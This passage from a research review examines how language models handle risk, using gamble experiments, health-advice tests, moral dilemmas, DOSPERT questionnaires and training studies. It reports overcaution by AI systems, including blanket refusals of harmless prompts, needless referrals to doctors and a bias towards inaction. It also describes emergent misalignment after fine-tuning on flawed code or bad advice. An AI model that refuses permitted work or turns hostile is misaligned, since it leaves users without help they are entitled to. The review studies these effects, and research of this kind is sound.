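| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 | −0.67 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 | −0.35 | −0.45 |
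| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 | +0.39 | −0.73 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 | +0.02 | −0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 | +0.06 | −0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 | −0.10 | unusable |

Five of the nine models (Opus 5, Gemini, Kimi, GLM and Llama) reliably distinguished between recipients, and all five were most cautious when playing for a human. Their caution could be a protective habit from safety training. It could also be a reasonable guess, since the researchers asked the models to estimate the human's preferences and most people are somewhat risk-averse.

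Giving the tokens a use usually increased caution. Of the 20 statistically reliable changes across all the comparisons, 18 were towards the sure amount. Opus 5 reacted to processors and steering but not to money for a human, Gemini reacted only to the money, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not react to any of the uses.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol became more cautious when the researchers replaced tokens with large sums of money. They offered six models gambles that paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the risk at $10 million. The share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini, and from 10% to 24% for Sonnet 5. Llama and Qwen stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout.

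Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models may have copied this pattern from people, or that alignment training may make them more careful as the consequences grow. The first explanation fits the numbers quite well. A person with $50,000 in savings and logarithmic utility would give up almost nothing at $10 and about 13% at $10 million, which is close to what Opus 5 and Gemini gave up at the top of the range.

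### Newer models act on the numbers

OpenAI's full-size models have moved steadily towards neutrality on the 20-token gamble. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, GPT-5.1 was most of the way to neutral at 9.29, and GPT-5.6 was neutral. Stories also affect newer models less. The researchers gave the same battery to an older model from each of seven families, and the story or game changed the older models' choices in 65 of 131 usable cases, compared with 43 of 141 for their successors. It changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 situations and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13, but changed their successors' choices only in the investment story.

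When they chose the option with the lower expected value, most of the older models had usually calculated that value correctly but given more weight to something in the story. Newer models more often decide by the calculation alone. Among GPT answers that followed the expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

This trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training makes models more cautious about everything, because developers kept training their models for safety during these years while caution in this kind of task mostly fell. But the trend doesn't rule out a general caution trait. A model that relies on calculation when it has the odds might still be cautious when a user asks about a career change without giving any odds.

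### Unstable answers and refusals from Claude

Opus 5's sensitivity to domains might partly be sensitivity to wording. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, while the standard deviations for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 all stayed below 0.04. Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others. Showing it all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, more than the 1.12-token gap between playing for itself and playing for a human.

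Wording probably doesn't explain the largest shifts, though. On the scale from worst to best payoff, 1.46 tokens is only about 0.07, compared with 0.44 for the autonomy story. Rewording moved models' switching points by 0.15 to 0.24 in stories where a low outcome just meant less of something, such as revenue, but by at most 0.06 in stories where it had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing. A researcher comparing domains would therefore need several versions of each story, especially the vaguer ones.

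Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of the main analysis because it refused so often. It refused every time when playing for itself with tokens that had no use, and 69% of the time when playing for a human. It also refused 70% of the stories about AI systems and 33% of those about human policy. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of about 36,000 requests.

Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy story 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, although the choice was the same. The refusals came with a code from a safety filter but no reason. The paper calls this more extreme risk aversion, but the effect of order suggests a surface habit at most, and it may be a habit of the filter rather than the model.

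### Health advice that errs towards the doctor

The medical story calls for a policy with exact odds, but people who ask a chatbot about their health usually describe a worry. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, argue that chatbots answer such worries too cautiously and that this can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In August 2025 they put 21 questions to the public web versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and a large Qwen model. Two team members who have or had OCD helped write the questions, based on their own real and imagined concerns.

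Gemini recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 11 of its 21 answers, GPT-5 in 4 and Qwen in none. Gemini acknowledged that the risk was low in 62% of its answers, compared with 95% for GPT-5 and 100% for Qwen. In one question, the user wasn't sure whether a dog that had passed close by had touched them. Gemini advised treating any skin exposed to saliva and contacting medical authorities immediately about rabies, while GPT-5 and Qwen replied that the risk was very low.

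These results are more a demonstration than a measurement. One of the people who wrote the questions also labelled the answers, and a second person checked only ten. The two agreed every time on whether an answer recommended an unnecessary visit, but only one of the ten did. The questions were also deliberately about tiny risks, so a chatbot that reassured everyone would have scored very well. Guo and colleagues say they did not test for too little caution. We therefore can't tell from this study whether Qwen judges health risks well or would also reassure someone with a serious illness.

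A chatbot that can't tell high risks from low ones may send too many people to the doctor even if it isn't averse to risk. Suppose that missing an emergency is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. A visit is then worth advising whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 200, or 0.5%. A chatbot that can tell a 0.001% risk from a 1% risk will recommend a visit only for the second, while one that can't will send both users to the doctor if their average risk is above 0.5%. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that developers use caution to compensate for weak reasoning. If they are right, a more capable model could give less cautious advice even if its developer weighs the harms the same way.

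One example supports this explanation. A user wrote that a "softball bat" had touched their bare skin and left a small, deep wound, and asked about rabies. Gemini and Qwen recommended immediate medical attention, apparently because they mistook the bat for an animal. GPT-5 explained the difference between the two kinds of bat. Qwen, which had recommended no unnecessary visits in the 21 main questions, looked extremely cautious here because it misunderstood the question.

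### Doing nothing in moral dilemmas

In ethics, the best-documented form of apparent caution is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the human participants did.

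The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. For example, someone who hates a job that helps a lot of people could be asked either whether they would quit or whether they would stay. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option in such problems about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not.

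Many of the models were also biased towards saying "no". In a later study, the researchers adapted everyday dilemmas from the forum Reddit and asked about each in two versions, one about doing something and one about not doing it. People's answers to the two versions differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while the models' differed by 9.8 to 33.7. A model that tends to say "no" will advise against confronting a friend and also against staying silent, so its advice depends on how the user phrases the question.

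Neither tendency is the same as avoiding risk, because doing nothing can be the dangerous choice. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, give the example of a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not schedule the same operation itself. The patient faces the same risks in both cases, so a model that was avoiding the risks of surgery would advise against the operation both times.

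Lee and colleagues built a test with 218 pairs of questions to measure this. In one pair, a friend could put a badly injured deer out of its misery. One version asks whether you would tell the friend to do it, and the other asks whether you would stop the friend, who is about to do it. Someone who answers "no" to both has favoured inaction over any particular outcome for the deer. These are the shares of pairs in which models from three families did so:

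| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12 billion parameters) | 29.8% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8 billion) | 11.0% (70 billion) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27.4% (9 billion) | 16.5% (27 billion) |

GPT-4o mini favoured inaction in 45.0% of pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only 6.3%, but it favoured action in both versions of 22.7% of pairs, so it was inconsistent in the other direction.

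The rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas. The researchers chose scenarios on which models playing different moral philosophers disagreed, and the eight tested models averaged about 30% on these, compared with 17% on a random sample of the original scenarios. The test also always uses "no" to mean inaction, so a model that habitually says "no" would get the same score as one that prefers not to intervene. Cheung and colleagues found that habit in most of the models they tested, so some of what this test measures is probably a preference for the word "no".

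Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also alter models' moral judgements. They conclude that some earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up.

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version its developer tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and "no". This is better evidence about training than a comparison between companies' models, because all three versions started from the same family of pretrained models. Centaur's result also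 suggests that whether fine-tuning creates these biases depends on its content.

It still doesn't show that harmlessness tuning is the cause. Chatbot training also teaches a model to follow instructions and write in a style that users like, and either could also make it more likely to answer "no". Harmlessness tuning is a plausible cause because it gives a model so much practice in declining. If it is the cause, safety training would have spread beyond harmful requests, but as a tendency to answer "no" rather than a dislike of uncertain outcomes.

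### Social and recreational risks

*Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports scores for all five domains. The researchers gave twelve models the 50-item version of DOSPERT, which has ten items per domain. They expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum, so the lowest possible score is 20. The averages below come from their published scores.

| Domain | Average of 12 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
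|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 22 | 20 | 28 |
| Health and safety | 33 | 20 | 52 |
| Financial | 55 | 36 | 80 |
| Social | 66 | 52 | 74 |
| Recreational | 70 | 52 | 82 |

The models were most cautious in ethics and health, the domains closest to the harmlessness training data, and readily said they would take social and recreational risks. We would expect this pattern if safety training had made them more cautious only in certain domains. But people also say they are much less willing to take ethical risks than social ones, and the 2024 study had no human group for comparison.

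Blais and Weber's averages for adults allow a rough comparison with the models. On a scale from 0% for the lowest possible score to 100% for the highest, people scored about 74% for social risks and 30% for ethical ones, while the models scored about 58% and 3%. The models were lower in both domains, but the gap was larger in ethics, where most of them gave the lowest rating to nearly every item. The two studies used different items and rating scales, so the exact gaps mean little. A model may also rate itself as extremely unlikely to shoplift because it has learned what a decent answer looks like, and it could learn this without any training on harmful requests.

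Models that scored high in one domain tended to score high in most of the others. Across the twelve models, the correlations among ethical, health, financial and recreational risks range from 0.51 to 0.88. Social risk correlated more weakly with the other domains, as low as 0.06 with financial risk, and Weber and colleagues found something similar in one of their student samples. The overall pattern could reflect a general factor in models. But much of it comes from three small open models (Vicuna, Qwen and Llama), which had the highest scores in both ethics and health. A tendency to choose higher numbers would also produce it.

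These scores can also be poor guides to behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest financial score of the twelve, yet it bet more than any other model in the investment game that Ouyang and colleagues ran. The newer Claude models tend to do the reverse, answering the questionnaire boldly but choosing cautiously in lotteries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused to answer the 2024 researchers' longer questionnaire about ethical lapses, such as taking home office supplies, so they could not place it on the same scale as the other models.

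Choices and advice provide less direct evidence about social risk. Cheung and colleagues' Reddit dilemmas concern roommates, partners and friends. The models' preference for inaction could discourage someone from raising a problem, but it would also discourage someone from ending a friendship or moving out, so it doesn't always favour the socially safe option. One story in the battery by Mikaelson and colleagues has a social element. An AI assistant can give hedged answers and keep a user satisfaction score of 66.5, or give direct, opinionated ones and score either 88 or 45. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek treated this as they would any gamble with those numbers.

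The only evidence on recreation in these studies is the questionnaire scores. We can't infer from a rating of 4 out of 5 for bungee jumping what the model would advise a user who wanted to jump, or whether it would advise a healthy twenty-year-old and someone with a heart condition differently. To test this directly, researchers could ask the model for advice about the same activity while varying the danger, the benefit and the user's experience separately.

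### What refusal rates say about domains

If caution were specific to certain domains, models might also refuse harmless requests about some subjects more often than others. Early tests of over-refusal no longer help much in checking this. XSTest, from 2023, contains harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six recent models on ten public collections of prompts. The models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer and harder collection.

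The difference between those rates reflects the collections, so it can't be used to judge whether models refuse more questions about medicine than about money. *RefusalBench* (2026) concentrates on one subject, biological research. Models refused 30.2% of its prompts overall, but the rate ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Amazon Nova Pro to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers wrote as legitimate research requests. Even within one subject, refusal rates can differ so much between models that a single average would hide most of the variation.

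Whether a model refuses may also depend less on the subject than on what the user asks for. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusals disappeared in 263 cases. A model that strongly avoided a whole subject should also have refused to explain it, so these refusals look more like a way to avoid providing something usable.

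Some refusals come from a separate classifier run by the provider, not from the model. On the OR-Bench-Hard collection, such a classifier caused 73.7% of the over-refusals attributed to Opus 5. Retraining the model to be less cautious would not remove those refusals.

### Why these comparisons can't isolate safety training

We could attribute a difference between two models to safety training only if they were alike in everything else that affects how they take risks. Released models never are, and the studies above show several other influences on risk-taking.

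Size is one of them. Llama 3.1 8B favoured inaction more than four times as often as Llama 3.1 70B, although both come from the same developer and generation. On the 20-token gamble, GPT-4.1 was risk-averse, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly risk-seeking, with a certainty equivalent of 10.02. Their safety training may also have differed, but the results can be explained without such a difference.

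Training in reasoning can also change how cautious a model appears. Mikaelson and colleagues found that early models were closer to neutral when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. Training a model to reason better about mathematics could therefore accidentally make it bolder with lotteries. If the developer had also increased the model's safety training, comparing the old and new models might make it seem that safety training reduces caution.

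Pretraining data also differ. The 2024 DOSPERT researchers speculate that Qwen2.5 was willing to take financial risks because of financial material in its training data, while a model trained on more pension advice might be more careful. What a company adds around the model can also affect its behavior. Guo and colleagues noticed that some chatbots behaved differently on the web than through the programming interface, possibly because of different system prompts, the hidden instructions that a provider puts before the user's message. They tested the web versions because most people use those. That makes sense for studying users' experience, but it makes the effect of training harder to identify.

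Mikaelson and colleagues' nine models are too few to separate this many influences. Testing more models would help only if researchers could measure the influences and the influences varied independently. There is no common measure of how much safety training a model has received, and the influences probably vary together, since a company that spends more on safety training may also build larger models and add stricter filters.

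Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which come from the same company and generation, show how easily such a comparison could mislead. Opus 5 was much more cautious in the stories, but Sonnet 5 was more cautious in the gambles for up to $10 million. Someone might therefore conclude that Anthropic had given Opus 5 more safety training, or less, depending on which test they looked at.

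## When a model is trained on one kind of risk, how far does the change spread?

When training changes how a model takes risks, the change tends to carry over to different sums of money much more than to other areas of life. Models that learn to avoid small gambles often avoid enormous ones too. But when researchers trained a model on lotteries and then gave it the DOSPERT questionnaire, its answers changed mostly in the financial domain. Training on bad advice has the broadest effects, although it may spread a readiness to cause harm rather than a willingness to take risks.

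These experiments changed models' choices, character or advice directly, without ordinary harmlessness data. They therefore provide evidence about how far a change in risk-taking spreads, but not about whether safety training causes such a change.

### From $100 to astronomical sums

The easiest kind of spread to test is from small gambles to large ones. Forethought cares about this kind because an AI whose goals conflict with ours might still cooperate if it preferred a likely, modest payment to a small chance of gaining far more by rebelling. Developers can't train an AI on real choices with the world at stake, so its caution would have to carry over from small gambles.

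Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100. The correct answers were the choices of someone with the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is the change in their wealth in dollars. For this chooser, an even chance of x dollars or nothing has a certainty equivalent of

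−100 × ln(0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.01x))

That is $38 for a prize of $100 and about $69 for a prize of $1,000. It stays at about $69 for larger prizes because the curve is almost flat beyond a few hundred dollars. Someone whose utility is x^0.71 would also value the $100 gamble at about $38, but the $1,000 gamble at about $377.

One of the test questions offers a model with $70,000 in the bank these options:

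- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

The second option is worth about $679,000 on average, and the first about $14,000. The target chooser still takes the first because it has a smaller chance of ruin.

Before training, Qwen3-8B made the safe choice on about 2% of the questions with astronomical stakes. This fits Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that the same model is close to risk-neutral at every stake up to $10 million. After training on small gambles, the rate rose to about 70% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 52% with DPO and 39% with a steering vector. Tie training, a variant of SFT that includes questions where two or more options are equally good, also raised it to about 70%.

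*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) repeated three of these methods on four newer models. The table shows how often each model made the safe choice at astronomical stakes. The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Before | SFT | Tie training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 69% | 46% | 41% |
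| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 12% | 12% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4% | 63% | 58% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 34% | 87% | 4% |

Tie training worked best on the larger Gemma model and did very little for the larger Qwen model, while DPO did the opposite. Testing one model is therefore not enough to show how far the effects of a kind of training spread.

Zhang and colleagues describe the caution as spreading across 98 orders of magnitude. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because the target chooser treats all very large gains as about equally good, so the correct answer is often the option with the smaller chance of loss. A model that had learned that rule from small gambles could apply it to numbers of any size.

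The benchmark includes a partial check for such shortcuts. In one question, the first option pays $749 with a probability of 82% and otherwise nothing. The second pays about $2,000 with a probability of 80%, $10.50 with a probability of 6% and otherwise nothing. The second is less likely to pay nothing, so someone who only wanted to avoid that outcome would take it. The target chooser narrowly prefers the first, because $10.50 is not much better than nothing and $749 is almost as good as $2,000. In the repeat by Dhoot and colleagues, SFT versions of three of the four models answered about 96% of such questions correctly, so they had learned more than just to avoid getting nothing.

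### The model's own resources and other people's

A model could also learn to be careful with its own money without becoming careful with anything else. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's money with GPU-hours (time on the processors that run AI), lives saved or a user's money, and found that the caution partly carried over to these other stakes.

Dhoot and colleagues ran the same tests and added another method, character training, in which a model learns to answer as a described character would. They wrote lists of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They put the list in the prompt of one copy of the model, the teacher, but not in the prompt of another copy, the student.

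The student then answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, such as whether to leave a stable job for one with a 20% raise but less security. For each piece of text the student produced, the researchers compared how likely the student and the teacher were to produce it, then adjusted the student towards the teacher. If the training works, after 500 rounds the student behaves as if the list were still in its prompt. None of these questions had the lettered options and stated odds of the benchmark, so even the model's choices about its own money tested whether the training carried over to a different kind of question.

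The researchers tried twelve versions of the list. The table shows the version that worked best for each Gemma model on choices about the model's own money.

| Model and training | Its own money | GPU-hours | Lives saved | A user's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, before | 10% | 19% | 16% | 23% |
| SFT on choices | 66% | 74% | 52% | 73% |
| Tie training on choices | 59% | 83% | 51% | 78% |
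| Character training | 86% | 75% | 32% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 31B, before | 14% | 23% | 15% | 21% |
| SFT on choices | 47% | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| Tie training on choices | 89% | 54% | 35% | 81% |
| Character training | 91% | 81% | 15% | 26% |

The caution from character training spread well to GPU-hours but less well to users' money and to lives. The character description probably explains part of the difference for users' money, because it limits the caution to the model's own resources and has the model follow users' preferences about theirs. The larger Gemma mostly stayed within this limit, but the smaller one still became much more cautious with users' money.

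Dhoot and colleagues also trained Gemma 4 31B on a risk-seeking character with a similar limit. This version made the safe choice only 3% of the time with its own money but 41% of the time with a user's money, about twice the original model's rate. The same round of training can therefore make a model take more risks for itself and fewer for someone else. Harmlessness tuning mostly aims to protect other people, so it might make a model careful with a user's savings without changing the risks it takes with its own tokens.

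The weak spread to choices about lives may be desirable. Someone who applied the same utility curve to lives would value an even chance of saving a million people about as much as saving 69 people for certain. A model that refuses to trade that chance for 69 certain lives may still have learned caution.

The two Qwen models changed much less on these tests. Training on the best character raised the share of safe choices with the model's own money from 44% to 54% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 19% to 39% for Qwen3.8-27B. When the character description stayed in the prompt, both models chose safely about 85% of the time, so they could play the character but did not learn it well from training.

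The amount of training also mattered. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens (pieces of text), then changed sharply. The method differs from fine-tuning on a few dozen ethical examples, but the result is a reason not to assume that a small effect from a little training would stay small with more training.

As a control, the researchers trained each model on a character who looks after a small-town mineral museum and never mentions risk. This raised the share of safe choices Gemma 4 12B made with its own money from 10% to 22%. Training on something unrelated to risk can therefore change risk scores too, although the risk-averse character had a far larger effect. The harmlessness experiment on Mistral had no comparable control.

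### Changing how the question is asked

Caution that depends on the layout of a question isn't much of a trait. Dhoot and colleagues therefore tested the models on decisions in four new formats. They placed a decision inside a longer piece of work, had the model act by calling a software tool, replaced the odds with words such as "likely", or asked what share of a budget to put into a gamble. These are the average shares of answers that matched the target chooser's:

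| Model | Before | SFT | Tie training | DPO | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 55% | 57% | 52% | 90% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28% | 46% | 50% | 49% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 47% | 85% | 83% | 46% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 63% | 83% | 51% | 75% |

The effects of character training spread much further than those of training on choices in the Qwen models, but not in the Gemma models. The comparison somewhat favours character training because the researchers picked the best of twelve characters but ran each of the other methods once.

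The Qwen result is surprising because character training had changed those models so little in the original format. One possible explanation is that the models learned a way of working through decisions that they could use only when allowed to write at length. Under the character description, the model should write out its calculation before choosing. The original test included an instruction to think briefly and return only a letter, while the new tests had no such instruction. When Qwen3.5-9B decided how to split a budget, its typical answer was almost 4,000 tokens long.

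Training on choices sometimes had no effect in a new format. After SFT on 1,000 examples of risk-averse choices between listed options, both Qwen models still typically put 100% into the gamble when they had to name an amount in the budget question. Their answers were typically nine tokens long.

Gemma 4 31B had the opposite problem. The character-trained version chose correctly every time in the first three formats, where the safe option was always right. But when the researchers gave it 64 closer choices, in which the target chooser would narrowly prefer the gamble, it rejected the gamble every time. In the budget questions, it typically answered in two tokens and put in 0%, although the target chooser would usually have put in about 13%.

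This looks like a surface habit of picking whatever seems safest. The teacher's prompt contained the description, including the statement "I am risk-averse, not timid", and the teacher accepted all 64 gambles. The student copied the teacher's caution without its judgement about when to be cautious. If the researchers had tested only questions where the safe answer was correct, this would have looked like their best result.

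### From lotteries to the other DOSPERT domains

Money, GPU-hours and budgets are still fairly similar stakes. A general caution trait should also affect what a model says about health, friendships and sport. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* tests this by training a model on money lotteries and then giving it the DOSPERT risk-taking questionnaire.

The researchers generated thousands of choices between two lotteries, most with average payoffs between $100 and $1,000. They used a utility function to work out which option a given kind of chooser would prefer, then used DPO to make the model more likely to answer with that option's letter. For the DOSPERT test, they trained three versions of the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how each target chooser would value an even chance of $1,000 or $200, worth $600 on average.

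| Target chooser | Utility of x dollars | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | Proportional to x^6 | $891 |
| Slightly risk-averse | Proportional to x^0.29 | $491 |
| Moderately risk-averse | ln(x) | $447 |

The training worked for lotteries. On new questions, the three versions picked the target's preferred option 90% to 94% of the time. With four lotteries to choose from instead of two, they still did so 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

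On DOSPERT, the versions' ratings differed most for financial risks, where the risk-seeking version gave the boldest ratings. They differed much less for ethical, health, recreational and social risks. The researchers suggest that lottery training mainly changed the model's attitude to financial risk, as we would expect if the shift were confined to the trained domain.

A general preference for high or low numbers is an unlikely explanation, because the training rewarded letters, not numbers, and a habit of giving higher ratings would have raised the scores in all five domains. The risk-seeking version also rated the activities as less risky than the other versions did. Lottery training may therefore have changed the model's perception of risk as well as its willingness to take risks, which Weber and colleagues distinguish. The paper presents the domain scores only in a chart, so it's hard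 to say how small the changes outside finance were.

The experiment is better evidence about boldness than about caution. Before training, the curve that best described Qwen2.5-7B's lottery choices was proportional to x^0.34, close to the slightly risk-averse target of x^0.29. Training towards that target asked for little change, so we shouldn't expect much change in health or recreation either. The fitted curve predicted only about 75% of the model's choices, but results on the Grable and Lytton investment questionnaire agree with it. These are the scores before and after training, where higher means more willing to take financial risks:

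| Model | Before | Risk-seeking | Slightly averse | Moderately averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 27.76 | 30.92 | 26.28 | 26.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.64 | 28.92 | 25.20 | 24.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained | 26.92 | 29.56 | 26.66 | 26.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.72 | 28.14 | 23.56 | 22.46 |

Risk-seeking training raised the scores by 2.6 to 5.4 points. Moderately risk-averse training lowered them by 0.3 to 1.6 points, and slightly risk-averse training raised one of them. If training on cautious lottery choices barely changes answers to another questionnaire about money, then unchanged answers about skydiving are weak evidence that caution stays within one domain. A fairer test would train a model to choose much more cautiously than it already does, and check that its financial answers had changed before testing other domains.

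Nobody seems to have given DOSPERT to the character-trained models. Their character description was about resources, but their training questions covered 16 subjects, including health and insurance, careers, and sports strategy.

### From choices to self-description

Training a model to make certain choices can also change how it describes itself. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained GPT-4o to pick the riskier option in multiple-choice questions about economic decisions. The examples never described this behaviour, yet the trained model described itself as bold and risk-seeking. This suggests that the model learned more than which letter to pick.

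Dhoot and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't always happen. The researchers asked their models whether they would say each of 1,000 statements, such as one about preferring government bonds to shares even if bonds pay less. The self-description score in the table is the share of answers that match a risk-averse person's. A model that gives the same answer to everything scores 50%.

| Model and training | Safe choices with its own money | Risk-averse self-description |
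|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, before | 14% | 51% |
| Tie training on choices | 89% | 53% |
| Best character | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before | 19% | 53% |
| Characters written as procedures (average of 6) | 30% | 66% |
| Characters written as statements (average of 6) | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before | 44% | 73% |
| All characters (average of 12) | 49% | 64% |

Tie training made Gemma 4 31B choose almost as cautiously as character training did, but hardly changed how it described itself. For Qwen3.8-27B, the wording of the character greatly affected how the model described itself but only slightly affected its choices. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" changed its self-description much more than procedures such as checking the value of each extra dollar. Qwen3.5-9B became slightly more cautious in its choices but described itself as less cautious.

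Several differences could explain why GPT-4o's self-description changed and Gemma's did not. GPT-4o is probably a much larger model. Its training also rewarded the riskier option every time, which is easy to summarise in a word, whereas Gemma learned a rule that sometimes favours the gamble. The two models were also asked different questions about themselves. We can't say which of these differences matters without an experiment that varies them one at a time.

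After character training, a model's almost perfect self-description is weaker evidence of spread than it seems, because the student learned to imitate a teacher whose prompt stated that it was risk-averse. The change in the student's lottery choices is better evidence. For a model trained only on choices, self-description is the more demanding test. A fall in DOSPERT scores after safety training could therefore mean different things, depending on whether the training data described the model's character or only gave examples of how to behave.

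### Bad advice and good conduct

Some training has effects far outside its subject. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims that its developers and users would reject. This misalignment is called emergent because nobody trained the model to give those answers.

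In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used training data much closer to DOSPERT's domains. They trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Some models gave misaligned answers to general questions up to 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team found a similar spread from wrong advice in eight fields.

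Training on reckless advice about money or sport changed how the models behaved everywhere, but this may not reflect a general appetite for risk. The advice was harmful as well as risky, and the tests measured harmful answers, not willingness to gamble. Someone who talks a stranger into a terrible investment may be malicious without liking risk. Bad medical advice can even be too cautious, such as telling a patient to avoid a safe operation they badly need.

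Researchers could separate the effects of risk and harm by training two models on different financial advice. One would learn from bold advice that suits the user, such as telling a young person with a secure income to hold shares for retirement. The other would learn from timid advice that harms the user, such as telling the same person to keep everything in cash for forty years. If the first model became bolder about health and sport, an attitude to risk would have spread from finance. If the second became hostile, the harm in the advice would be the more likely cause.

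The breadth of these effects doesn't imply that good conduct spreads equally well. The OpenAI team found that a few hundred examples of good answers could largely restore a misaligned model, but that model had behaved well before the harmful training, so the examples may have brought back something it had already learned. Harmlessness tuning, by contrast, usually has to teach a model something new or strengthen what it already does.

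Training a model to be cautious doesn't seem to improve its other conduct much. Dhoot and colleagues tested their character-trained models for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, using multiple-choice questions about an AI's decisions. Gemma 4 31B averaged 89% on the power-seeking test both before and after training on the cautious characters, and its wealth-seeking score fell only from 81% to 80%.

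These two tests are hard to interpret, though. The risk-seeking character, for whom no amount of resources is ever enough, lowered the wealth-seeking score to 27%, while the mineral museum character raised it to 93%. The scoring may be reversed, since the results would make more sense if high scores meant less interest in wealth. Either way, the cautious characters barely changed the result.

The cautious characters made all four models less patient, meaning more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Caution could explain this, because a delayed reward may never arrive. But in the Qwen models, the museum character produced about half as large an increase without mentioning risk, so some of the impatience probably came from character training in general. In the larger Gemma model, the museum character made no real difference, while the cautious characters raised the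 share of impatient answers from 7% to 26%.

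## Why might training produce a general trait, and why might it not?

Harmlessness tuning could make a model cautious in general if the training examples are evidence about the assistant's character, or if the model uses one internal measure of risk for many kinds of decision. The effects would be much narrower if the model mostly learns to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. A model that calculates expected values could also look risk-neutral in gambles, whatever else it has learned. Researchers have found some evidence for each mechanism, but mostly in experiments about bad advice, refusals or gambles, so the predictions below for the five domains are inferences.

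### Training examples as evidence about character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain how training in one domain could affect behavior in others. In pretraining, a language model learns to write in the voices of many characters, because many kinds of people wrote the text it predicts. Later training settles which of these characters the assistant is. Each example makes characters who would have given that answer more likely and the rest less likely.

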